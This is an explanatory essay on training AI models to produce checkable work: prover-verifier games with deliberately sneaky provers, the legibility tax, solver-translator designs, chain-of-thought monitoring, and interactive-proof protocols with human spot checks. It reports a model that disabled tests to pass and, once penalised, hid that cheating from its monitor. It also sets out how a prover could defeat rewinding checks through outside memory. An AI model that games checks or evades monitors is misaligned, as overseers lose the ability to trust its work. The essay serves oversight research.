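A prover trained with the smallest verifier answered the question about the age of Shawna's father with a long string of phrases about "useful concepts" and a total of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small verifier may be unable to check the work. They suggest that when the verifier is as large as the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems, and the human evidence on the equal-sized verifier comes from the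 flawed pilot.

This range matters if people want to keep one trusted verifier while models improve. Suppose the verifier starts with 1/60 of the prover's computing power. That ratio would fall to 1/1,000 if the prover's computing power grew about 17-fold, and to 1/10,000 if it grew about 170-fold. If the ratio is what counts, developers would have to keep replacing the verifier with a larger one and find a reason to trust each replacement.

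But the verifier's own ability may matter, rather than the ratio. These comparisons varied the size of the verifier, so the smallest one was both furthest behind the prover and worst at arithmetic. A verifier that is good enough at grade-school maths might keep working however large the prover becomes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train larger provers against the same verifier.

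### One easy subject with known answers

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, whose problems are relatively easy and have solutions that follow fairly standard patterns. The starting prover had already seen some of the training problems. Training went similarly when they repeated it with a model that hadn't had the extra practice in maths, so the practice probably doesn't explain the result. They left harder mathematics, computer code and matters of preference for future work.

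The training also needs known answers, because researchers use them to label solutions as right or wrong for the verifier and to decide which solutions to reward in each role. A developer could train on contracts only if somebody had already established which ones were sound. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on subjects with known answers will also write checkable work in other subjects, but they didn't test this.

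Even in mathematics, matching the known answer doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct. The program that labelled solutions checked only the final answer, so it would mark a solution right even if it contained two errors that cancelled out. The contractors were supposed to judge the mathematics of the whole solution. This difference probably matters little on short arithmetic problems, but in a long proof or a legal argument, bad reasoning can easily lead to a true conclusion.

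Roytburg and colleagues give a reason to expect less from such training outside mathematics. On competition maths, the more successfully a weak model could continue a model's reasoning, the easier that model was for weak models to check. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after they adjusted for the length of the reasoning. They suggest that the weak models lacked facts they needed, which clearer reasoning wouldn't supply. They measured existing models and didn't train any to be more legible, so their results can't show whether training would help.

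### Attempts to repeat the result

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human experiment. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited the 2024 study for the finding that this kind of training makes solutions easier for people to check.

The closest thing to a replication is in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, where Yegon Kim and Juho Lee reproduced the original game to compare it with their own method. They used a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from different model families. They rescaled the verifier's scores and told the sneaky prover the correct answer, because training was too slow without these changes. They also changed the verifier loss, reinforcement-learning algorithm and prompts.

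Kim and Lee reproduced some of the original pattern. The helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round, as it had in OpenAI's experiment. In round 4, the sneaky prover still couldn't match the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped training. This fits the claim that verifiers become harder to fool. But Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people, so their replication isn't evidence about whether people benefit.

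An example from Kim and Lee gives some reason to doubt that ease of checking can be trained into a model. In their version of the game, a second model rewrites a finished solution to make it easier to check. One problem asks how many books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the helpful rewrite calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer 168, without showing that 42 + 126 = 168. The sneaky rewrite contains the same steps but gives 126. Kim and Lee describe the helpful rewrite as shorter and more direct, but a reader has to notice that the addition is missing and do it herself to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

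Sivakumaran and colleagues trained a model for a related goal by cutting off its reasoning partway through, giving it to three other models to finish, and rewarding the original model whenever they reached the same answer. The average legibility score, again from a language model, rose slightly from about 93 to 94.7 with this reward alone, and to 94.1 when they added separate training for correct answers. The other models were about as large as the one in training, so the experiment didn't test weak verifiers. The reward also didn't depend on whether the shared answer was right, so the method gives no protection against persuasive mistakes.

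Other studies with people changed how solutions look instead of training models to write checkable ones. *HoT* (2025) reports that people verified answers faster when the model's reasoning highlighted the facts it used from the question. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared four ways to display solutions to 125 participants, with errors inserted into some of the solutions.

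Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge a model's answers to competition maths problems, sometimes with the model's explanation and sometimes without it. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time with the answer alone and 80.9 percent with the explanation as well. The study was small and, unlike OpenAI's, had no time limit, but it shows that people may judge an answer well without help from the solution. In the OpenAI study, Kirchner and colleagues always showed their contractors a solution, so their results can't show how much it helped.

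Zhu and colleagues also tried to make finished explanations easier to check by having a model rewrite them. Numbered steps, more formal wording and simpler language all made grade-school maths answers harder for the judge models to assess. Rewriting helped when the model first compared the solution with several alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, the judges improved consistently only when a stronger model had checked the individual claims. The judges benefited from new information about where the answer might be wrong, so a prover trained to be checkable would have to learn to supply that information as well as a tidy layout.

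## What checkability costs in accuracy

A prover trained to write for a weaker reader may get fewer answers right than one trained only for correctness. In the grade-school math experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, checkability training made the prover more accurate, but training only for correctness raised its accuracy much further. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives the two accuracies as about 60 percent and 80 percent. This difference of about 20 percentage points is called the legibility tax, and it means the checkable model made about twice as many mistakes.

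A loss of accuracy this large would weaken the case for checkable work. Developers would have a reason not to train checkable models, because customers could get better answers from a competitor. Overseers who insisted on checkable work would keep pace only with a weakened model, while other people used stronger ones that nobody could check.

### Who could afford the tax

Kirchner and colleagues credit the idea of a legibility tax to Leike's 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Leike doesn't use the phrase there, but he describes a more general "performance tax", which is any loss of capability compared with an unaligned model. He separates it from the cost of developing the alignment method and from the delay before release.

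Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to make up the lost performance. If it always has to produce two answers and choose the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Suppose the checkable model had a 60 percent chance of solving any given problem, its attempts were independent, and a perfect verifier chose between them. Two attempts would then solve 84 percent of the problems, more than the 80 percent that the other model solves in one. But if the checkable model always solved the same 60 percent of problems and never the rest, more attempts wouldn't help. The accuracy figures alone therefore can't show whether a moderate amount of extra computing power would close the 20-point gap or whether the checkable model has permanently lost some ability.

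Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He mentions that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, but he warns that the products also differed in other ways.

He is much less worried about models that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If such research would otherwise cost 1 percent as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise its cost to only 11 percent. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much research is needed. This is reassuring for his plan to automate alignment research only if more computing power can make up for what the model has lost. It can't do so if the model has become unable to find a certain idea, even if the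 model works a hundred times as long.

### Where the loss may come from

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the reward Kirchner and colleagues used, which put convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. They also suspect that the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round because it shared a model with the sneaky prover.

A more basic problem is that Kirchner and colleagues' training required the model's chain of thought to also serve as its proof. False starts and abbreviations can help a model reach the answer but make the text harder to check. The researchers therefore think their measurement may overstate the loss of accuracy, and that a model that wrote its working and its proof separately might lose little or none.

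*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller loss in performance from a more modest requirement. The company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model that tended to mix languages in its chain of thought, so it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. The reward addressed only a small part of legibility, because a text can be entirely in English and still be impossible to check.

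Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, report no loss of accuracy from a more demanding reward. They trained small open models on puzzles and measured two properties of the reasoning:

- Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each point and measured how the probability of the final answer changed.
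- Sufficiency is whether the reasoning points to an answer by itself. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and had another model infer it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

When a 3-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for correct answers, causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Adding rewards for both properties improved them without reducing accuracy.

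This is evidence against a large, unavoidable loss of accuracy, but sufficiency is much easier to achieve than checkability. The model that read the reasoning was a strong one, nobody trained a sneaky prover to fool it, and its two answers could agree and both be wrong. Yu and colleagues also found that on tasks where the reasoning scored low on both measures, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well or better. When a model doesn't need its written reasoning, developers can presumably change the text without losing much accuracy. The loss is more likely to be large on problems that the model can solve only by writing out its work.

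### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to be as accurate as possible and another to turn the first model's working into a proof that people can read. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They train a solver only to get the right answer and then leave it unchanged. A translator receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it.

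Kim and Lee first had to change the definition of checkability. In the original definition, completeness requires the prover to be right on every problem, so a model that makes any mistakes can't fully satisfy it. Kim and Lee treat correctness as a separate property. Let v(x, z) again be the verifier's verdict on solution z to problem x, let s(x) be the solver's solution, and let τ(s(x)) be the translator's version of it. The translator should then satisfy three conditions:

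- Faithfulness: for every problem, τ(s(x)) gives the same final answer as s(x).
- Completeness: whenever the answer in τ(s(x)) is correct, the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every possible solution with an incorrect answer.

Kim and Lee call a translator checkable if some verifier meets the completeness and soundness conditions. Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it reflects how a model reached its answer, but Kim and Lee use "faithful" to mean only that the final answers match.

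Their game has a faithful translator and a sneaky translator, which are again one model with different instructions. The faithful translator has to argue convincingly for the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator for a wrong one. The researchers give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee prove that, as in the original game, an idealised version reaches an equilibrium exactly when all three conditions hold, but the theorem does not require the solver to be right.

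During training, the translator writes four versions of each solution in a given role. The researchers rescale the verifier's scores for the four versions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward for a version is −2 if it doesn't fit the role or if its rescaled score, v′, is 0 or less. Otherwise, the reward in the sneaky role is v′. In the faithful role, it is v′ if the solver was right and −v′ if the solver was wrong.

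The minus sign only weakly discourages the faithful translator from arguing well for the solver's mistakes. With four versions, v′ can't be higher than about 1.7, so an above-average version of a wrong solution always earns more than the −2 that a below-average version earns. When the solution is wrong, the translator therefore earns the most by making its version slightly more convincing than average.

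### What the translator preserved

Kim and Lee started both the solver and the translator from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. The verifier was a smaller model from 2024. After eight rounds, they tested the system on 1,024 grade-school maths problems and compared it with their own version of the original game.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
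| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, changing about two answers in 1,024. The net loss was about one correct answer.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Even a small, old model can easily copy a number. Writing an argument that a weak verifier can check is harder, and the accuracy figures don't measure success at that. Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. With an even smaller verifier, which had half a billion parameters, they saw little improvement in legibility. They ran no test with people.

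The figures also leave out how many correct solutions the verifier accepted. An overseer who uses only accepted work loses any correct answer the verifier rejects. Out of 1,000 problems, the solver and translator would answer 569 correctly. If the verifier accepted only 40 percent of those, she would have 228 correct answers to use, hardly more than the 223 she would get from the ordinary prover if the verifier accepted all of its correct answers. The translator may have removed the legibility tax, or it may only have replaced wrong answers with correct ones that the verifier rejects.

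The ordinary game's 22.3 percent is also a weak point of comparison. Its prover improved only about a quarter as much as the solver did, whereas OpenAI's improved about half as much. Kim and Lee say that another main cause of the prover's low accuracy could be that they didn't let it reason before writing its proof. If so, one model that reasoned in private and then wrote a proof might do nearly as well as two separate models. They suggest this approach for future work.

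Using a translator also requires more computation. If the rewrite is as long as the solution and the two models are the same size, it roughly doubles the computation needed to produce an answer. The increase would be much smaller for a model that reasons for many pages and needs only a short proof.

### Wrong answers in a clear form

The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and the translator had to write a clear argument for the wrong answers too. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that in these cases the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to get the verifier to accept something false.

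In the paper's library problem, the sneaky translator's wrong total of 126 books was also the solver's answer before training, when the solver made the same mistake honestly. A verifier can't distinguish the mistake from the deception, but it doesn't need to if it detects that the total omits the first day's books.

The system therefore depends heavily on soundness. Suppose the solver is right 57 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. About 92 percent of accepted answers would then be correct. If the translator argued so well for the solver's mistakes that the verifier accepted 60 percent of them, that figure would fall to about 67 percent. A faithful translator has to keep a mistake it notices, whereas a helpful prover in the original game can correct a mistake while writing its solution and gets no reward for defending a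 wrong answer.

The translated solution, like any solution written to be checked, may reveal little about how the solver found its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows, using synthetic grade-school maths, that even a model's original working can be unrelated to the problem. Models trained on problems paired with worked steps from other problems kept much of their ability to give correct answers, but none of the steps they wrote passed a check against the problem being solved.

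### Keeping the solver's reasoning free

An overseer may still want to read the solver's original reasoning, because it can contain signs of misconduct that would be missing from a polished proof. Kirchner and colleagues worried that training a model to write a legible chain of thought could make it less accurate and better at hiding its intent. They preferred a translator partly for this reason.

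OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a test of a closely related worry. The researchers gave a model programming tasks that required passing a set of tests. The model sometimes cheated by disabling the tests, and often stated its plan in its chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second model, acting as a monitor, caught much more of the cheating when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only the first model's actions. The researchers then lowered the first model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its thoughts. The model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

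OpenAI's result may not carry over completely, because it came from penalising the model for suspicious thoughts, whereas checkability training rewards clear and convincing solutions. The monitor that set the penalty also had access to only the chain of thought, which made it easier to evade than one with access to the actions too. But a verifier that scores the reasoning could create a similar incentive. If it gave lower scores to solutions containing "I'm guessing here", the model could learn to omit the admission and keep guessing. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, and suggests that developers who want to show users a cleaner version use a separate model to summarise it.

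Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will stay readable, as Kirchner and colleagues found when they trained for correct answers alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is more encouraging about larger models. In two of the company's major training runs, reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour and other properties from the reasoning, though much longer training might. The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. They call the extra computing power and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". A developer who used a translator to avoid the legibility tax might still incur this one.

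An overseer could then use the rewritten proof to check the answer and the original reasoning to monitor the solver. Overseers outside the company may get only the rewrite. Roytburg and colleagues had to exclude GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their study of legible reasoning because the developers gave outside users only summaries of those models' reasoning.

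## Does a sound check remove the need to trust the prover?

An overseer who receives a finished proof, but not the reasoning behind it, can rely only on her check. According to the argument for checkable work, a sound check is enough. Complexity theorists can prove that some checks are sound against every possible prover, and in 2026 researchers extended such proofs to certain tasks that involve human judgment. These guarantees hold only under certain conditions, and an overseer needs reason to believe those conditions are met.

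### Every prover, or only the attacks somebody tried

The main evidence that Kirchner and colleagues' trained verifiers are sound is that certain attacks failed. A new kind of attack might still fool the verifiers, and the paper's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes a perfect verifier is available.

A hand-written check can give a much stronger guarantee, that no prover, however capable, can get a wrong answer past it. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and adds that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21.

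Other checks rely on chance. Freivalds' check tests whether C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 independent runs is less than one in a million. The soundness error, s, is the highest probability that a wrong answer passes.

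In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to pass checks of this kind. The verifier is a fixed program, proved sound for the task, that may question the model over several rounds. Only the prover learns, so these self-proving models fall between checkability training and the classical theory.

| | Verifier | Prover | Grounds for believing the verifier is sound |
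|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability training | Trained model | Trained model | Attacks that failed |
| Self-proving models | Fixed program | Trained model | A proof that covers every prover |
| Classical interactive proofs | Fixed program | Any prover, with a known strategy for honest ones | A proof that covers every prover |

The guarantee about the prover holds only on average over questions. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier of its answer to a randomly drawn question with probability at least β. Suppose β is 90 percent and the soundness error s is 1 percent. Then at most 1 percent of questions can end with the verifier accepting a wrong answer. The model must therefore be right at least 89 percent of the time, and at most about 1.1 percent of accepted answers are wrong.

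By the same reasoning, if a model passed only 2 percent of the time, half of its accepted answers could be wrong. The overseer can fix this without learning anything about the model, by repeating the questioning with fresh random choices. Six independent runs would reduce s from 1 percent to one in a trillion. Repetition doesn't help in the same way with a trained verifier, which may make the same mistake every time.

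Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. Developers can collect these by running an honest prover, if they have a fast one, or sometimes by working backwards. For example, finding the prime factors of p − 1 is hard for a large prime p, but a developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime.

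In the other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model answers the verifier's questions itself and learns only from the attempts that pass. Some attempts must pass from the start, so Amit and colleagues suggest using transcript learning first. Neither method changes the verifier, so if training goes badly, the overseer gets fewer usable answers, but the chance of a wrong answer passing is still no higher than the soundness error.

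They tested these methods on a simple arithmetic task. For anything else, somebody has to design a proof system. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) identifies this reliance on hand-crafted verifiers as the main difference from methods that also train the verifier. It also describes an alternative that uses small learned components to verify a larger model by examining its internals. This gives stronger guarantees than only questioning the model, but it doesn't yet scale to the larger problems and models in the paper's experiments.

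### Why human judgment breaks the classical proofs

Amit and colleagues' method applies to any task with an interactive proof. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that every problem in PSPACE has one. A small example of the technique used to prove the theorem shows what the technique requires.

Take two guests, Ana and Ben, and the single condition that at least one of them comes. Let a and b be 1 for a guest who is invited and 0 otherwise. The formula g(a, b) = a + b − ab equals 1 if the list meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, so adding up g over all four possible lists counts the good ones. The prover claims that there are three:

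1. The prover adds up g over both choices for Ben and sends the result as a formula in a alone, a + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 7. The prover now has to show that g(7, b) adds up to 7 + 1 = 8 over both choices for Ben, and sends the formula 7 − 6b. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 7 + 1 = 8.
3. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 5. The prover's formula gives −23. The verifier works out g(7, 5) = 7 + 5 − 35 = −23 and accepts.

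A prover that falsely claimed four good lists would have to send a different first formula, such as 2a + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks a from a large range, the false formula will almost certainly give the wrong value. At a = 7, it gives 15 instead of 8. The prover then has another false claim to defend, and in the last step the verifier computes the true value of g. With 50 guests, the method takes 50 rounds, although there are 2^50 possible lists. (In practice, both sides do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

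The last step needs a formula for g, because the verifier must evaluate g at a = 7 and b = 5, which don't describe any guest list. If the host accepted or rejected lists by taste, she could decide on any real list, but she couldn't assign a value to one with Ana set to 7 and Ben set to 5.

When complexity theorists model a judge like this as an oracle, they say that a proof system relativizes if it works for any oracle. The proof system behind IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

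Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that some computations with an oracle have no efficient interactive proof. For instance, suppose an oracle makes 1,000 unrelated judgments, and the computation returns whether the number of favourable ones is odd or even. Changing any one judgment reverses the result, so a verifier that skips even one can't rule out that the prover lied about it.

One response is debate, in which two models argue for opposing claims to the verifier. Its guarantees assume that one of the models is truthful. Chen and colleagues instead keep a single untrusted prover and restrict the computation.

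### Spot checks on a robust computation

The main restriction is that the computation must be robust, meaning that its result doesn't change if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues consider this a natural requirement for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much.

Robustness makes spot checks powerful. Suppose a funder wants to know whether a majority of 100 experts would approve a research plan. Asking all of them is too expensive, so she has a model write down what each expert would say, and its list shows 60 approvals. If 50 or fewer would really approve, at least ten entries must be false. She picks entries at random and asks those experts. Each check has at least a 10 percent chance of hitting a false entry, so t checks miss them all with probability at most

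(1 − 0.1)^t.

For 29 checks, this is 4.7 percent. If she never asks the same expert twice, 25 checks keep it below 5 percent. Without the list, she would have to ask about 70 of the 100 experts to tell 60 approvals from 50 with a 5 percent risk of error either way. The untrusted list is useful because she only has to find a lie in it, which is easier than estimating the vote herself.

Now suppose the 100 judgments are about the clauses of a contract, and the contract is acceptable only if every clause is sound. A single false judgment can then change the result. If one clause is bad, the overseer finds it only by checking that clause, so she has to check 95 of the 100 for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

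Chen and colleagues' example of a long contract is fragile in this way if every passage has to be correct. They suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human mistakes, but a prover can concentrate its lies on one clause. If five people judged each clause and all five rejected one, the prover could hide that by falsifying three of the 500 entries. The overseer would then need 316 random checks for a 95 percent chance of catching a lie, so the redundancy would increase her work.

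The spot-check calculation also assumes that the list is fixed before the overseer chooses what to check. Otherwise the model could answer each check truthfully and lie only about the entries nobody checked, so all 29 checks would pass even though the total was false. The funder can demand the whole list and count the approvals when there are 100 entries, but with millions of entries and a complicated calculation on top of them, she needs a way that takes less work to commit the model to a list and confirm that it leads to the claimed result.

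Chen and colleagues' protocols combine three parts:

- The prover commits to its list of questions and answers, for example by sending a short fingerprint of it that would reveal any later change.
- The prover shows that the rest of the computation, using the listed answers in place of the oracle, gives the claimed result. This part doesn't involve the oracle, so classical methods work.
- The verifier picks random entries, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

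If the result is wrong but the first two parts hold up, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be false, so the spot checks will probably find a false one.

The protocol is harder to design when later questions depend on earlier answers, as when a reviewer looks at clause 12 only because another reviewer flagged clause 3. One early lie can then change which questions follow. Chen and colleagues divide the questions into levels and check each level, using the fingerprints to stop the prover from changing its answers between levels.

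Some of their protocols are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier then needs few answers from the oracle, but its other work still grows with the size of the computation. Another version uses cryptography to reduce this work, which then grows with 1/ε and the length of the input. That version is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time.

They also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust, in which the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so checking one random point is very likely to expose a false list. The oracle has to answer at points like a = 7, which a database can do if somebody has converted it into a polynomial, but a person can't.

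### Rewinding the model

Another way to stop a prover from changing its story is to question two provers separately. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains the original intuition by comparing the provers to suspects trying to cover up a crime. Neither prover knows what the other was asked, so the verifier can compare their answers. With two provers, a verifier can check a very long computation while exchanging only short messages.

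Guan and colleagues get a similar effect from one model. An overseer who controls the machine that runs the model can save the model's state, ask a question, restore that state and ask another. Restoring the state erases the first exchange, so each answer can depend only on the saved state and the current question. The answers to all possible questions are therefore fixed once the state is saved, even if nobody has written them down. The saved state has to include whatever the model uses to make random choices, or the model could answer the same question differently the second time.

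In their protocol, the prover records the whole calculation, including the oracle's answers, and encodes the record so that any two different records differ in a large share of their symbols. The verifier reads a few symbols to test whether the calculation gives the claimed result. It then recovers some randomly chosen oracle answers from the record and compares them with the real oracle's. The verifier restores the model before reading each symbol.

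In the basic version of the protocol, the verifier checks (ln 6)/ε oracle answers, rounded up. If ε is 10 percent, that is 18 answers, and a false claim passes at most a third of the time. Thirteen runs reduce the chance of it passing every time to less than one in a million and take 234 questions to the oracle in total. That would be pointless for a vote among 100 experts, since there are only 100 judgments to check, but the number of questions would be the same for 100 million judgments.

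The verifier first reads a description of the computation, only once for any number of inputs. After that, its running time grows roughly with the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The protocol uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues think this is prudent while AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under scrutiny, for instance through the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

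Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right about 59 percent of the time. Each circuit (a calculation laid out as a network of elementary steps, or gates) ran the classifier on many six-pixel views of one picture and took a majority vote on a proposed digit. The circuits had between 256 and about 67 million oracle gates, each of which queries the oracle once, and the soundness error stayed below about one in a trillion.

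| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle queries (median) | Verifier's time compared with running the circuit | Prover's time compared with running the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2^16 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2^22 | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 2^26 | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

Across all circuit sizes, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries. The number hardly changed with size because it depends on robustness, the share of answers that would have to change to reverse the vote, which was a little over 30 percent in a typical circuit. At the largest size, the circuit made about 840,000 times as many queries as the verifier. The verifier saved computing time only above about seven million gates, but the oracle's answers were stored and took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. The number of queries would matter far more if human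 experts had to answer them.

The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes, but it doesn't show that the protocol was needed. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for such a lopsided vote, a verifier could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when a circuit does more with the oracle's answers or uses them to choose later questions. Guan and colleagues also selected pictures whose smallest circuits were fairly robust, and they didn't count the work of restoring the prover, which for a large language model means copying its state every time.

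The guarantee from rewinding holds only if the prover has no memory outside the saved state. If a model could write to a file, send a message to another model or leave a trace in a search log, it could find out after a rewind what the verifier had already asked and adapt its answers. It might even be able to tell from a clock that time had passed. An overseer can probably enforce this condition for a model that only reads and writes text inside a closed machine, but doing so would be much harder for an agent that works on the internet.

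### When the person checking makes mistakes

In the protocols that use an oracle, human judgments define what is correct, and the same question always gets the same answer. Real reviewers get tired and misread things. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a claim is true or false whatever the reviewer thinks, and that she may carry out a check incorrectly.

In their protocol, the reviewer checks one detail of a claim at a time. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to reach a threshold she set in advance. If she runs out of rounds before then, she rejects it. She wants the probability of accepting a false claim to be at most δ, and the probability of rejecting a true claim from an honest model to be at most γ.

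Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem for each target. Both theorems require per-round limits on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the reviewer makes a mistake.

- For false claims, the probability that she ever accepts one is at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. This holds even if the model adapts to her questions.
- For true claims, multiply together, over all the rounds, the probability that the model answers adequately and she checks the answer correctly. The probability that she accepts is at least this product, provided she has enough rounds to reach the threshold.

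The funder, like the conference organiser with her schedule, can easily reject a true claim by mistake. If she misreads an expert's reply 2 percent of the time and so fails a correct entry, a true claim passes all 29 checks with probability 0.98^29, or about 56 percent. To bring γ down to 5 percent, she could wrongly fail at most about one correct entry in 570.

She might also pass some false entries. If she misses 20 percent of those she checks, each check has an 8 percent chance of catching a lie instead of 10 percent, so she needs more checks. One way to reduce wrongful rejections is to have a second person check every entry she fails and reject the claim only if both fail it. The table assumes that the second person is equally fallible and that their mistakes are independent.

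| Checker | Checks needed to keep false acceptance below 5% | Probability that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 29 | 100% |
| Fails 2% of good entries | 29 | 56% |
| Also passes 20% of false entries | 36 | 48% |
| The same, with a second person reviewing every failure | 46 | 98% |

A second opinion helps a great deal here because two people judging independently rarely make the same mistake about a good entry. But it also gives false entries another chance to pass, so the funder needs more checks. If the experts' replies were ambiguous, both people might misread the same ones, and a second opinion would help less.

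The same arithmetic applies when the prover makes honest mistakes. Chen et al. and Guan et al. give the prover access to the oracle, so an honest prover's list contains no errors. But a model can only predict what human experts would say. If it got 2 percent of its predictions wrong, its honest list would also pass 29 perfect checks only about 56 percent of the time. A real protocol would have to tolerate some mismatches, so the overseer would need more checks to distinguish ordinary errors from fraud.

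Zhang and colleagues also ask whether a person with limited time and attention should check a claim all at once or in small parts. Small checks are easier, but each gets less of the person's effort and adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. In an example of checking the product of two matrices, five randomised checks met both targets, while doing the multiplication directly with the same total effort didn't. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, how demanding each task would be.

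Some evidence suggests that people struggle with this sort of division. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even a short part of an argument may be hard to assess without the rest.

In their own simulations, the researchers used language models as both prover and verifier, and tested them on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very difficult questions. The verifier challenged the prover's answers. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover had been told to defend.

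These mixed results don't contradict the theorems, because nobody has established a limit on how often a language model will accept a false claim when it questions another model in ordinary prose. The simulations also had no human participants, so they can't show how often people make mistakes when checking.

### What the overseer still has to trust

A sound check can make the prover's honesty unnecessary for deciding whether to accept a particular answer. The overseer still depends on several other things:

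- The verifier has to work as designed. Amit and colleagues call it the "anchor of trust" and picture a simple program in a trustworthy environment. If the program has a bug, a model trained to pass may find it.
- The claim has to express what she wants to know. As with a proof in Lean, a protocol can establish that most experts would approve a plan, but not that their approval was the right thing to ask about.
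- The human judgments have to be good. If a model writes a clause that misleads the experts, "the experts would approve" is a true entry, and every spot check will confirm it. The problem of persuasive wrong answers then reappears inside the oracle.
- The computation has to be robust, which can depend on answers the overseer hasn't seen. If the experts are really split 50 to 50, one lie is enough to create a majority. The funder protected herself by requiring 60 approvals, at the cost of turning down plans with narrower support, but a more complicated computation may have no such margin to ask for.
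- The prover must be unable to predict or evade the checks. The overseer has to choose them at random after the list is fixed, and she has to trust either the cryptography that fixes it or the isolation of the machine she rewinds.
- The reviewer's error rates have to stay within the assumed limits, including on material that a capable model has chosen or written. Nobody can derive these rates from the mathematics, so researchers would have to measure them.

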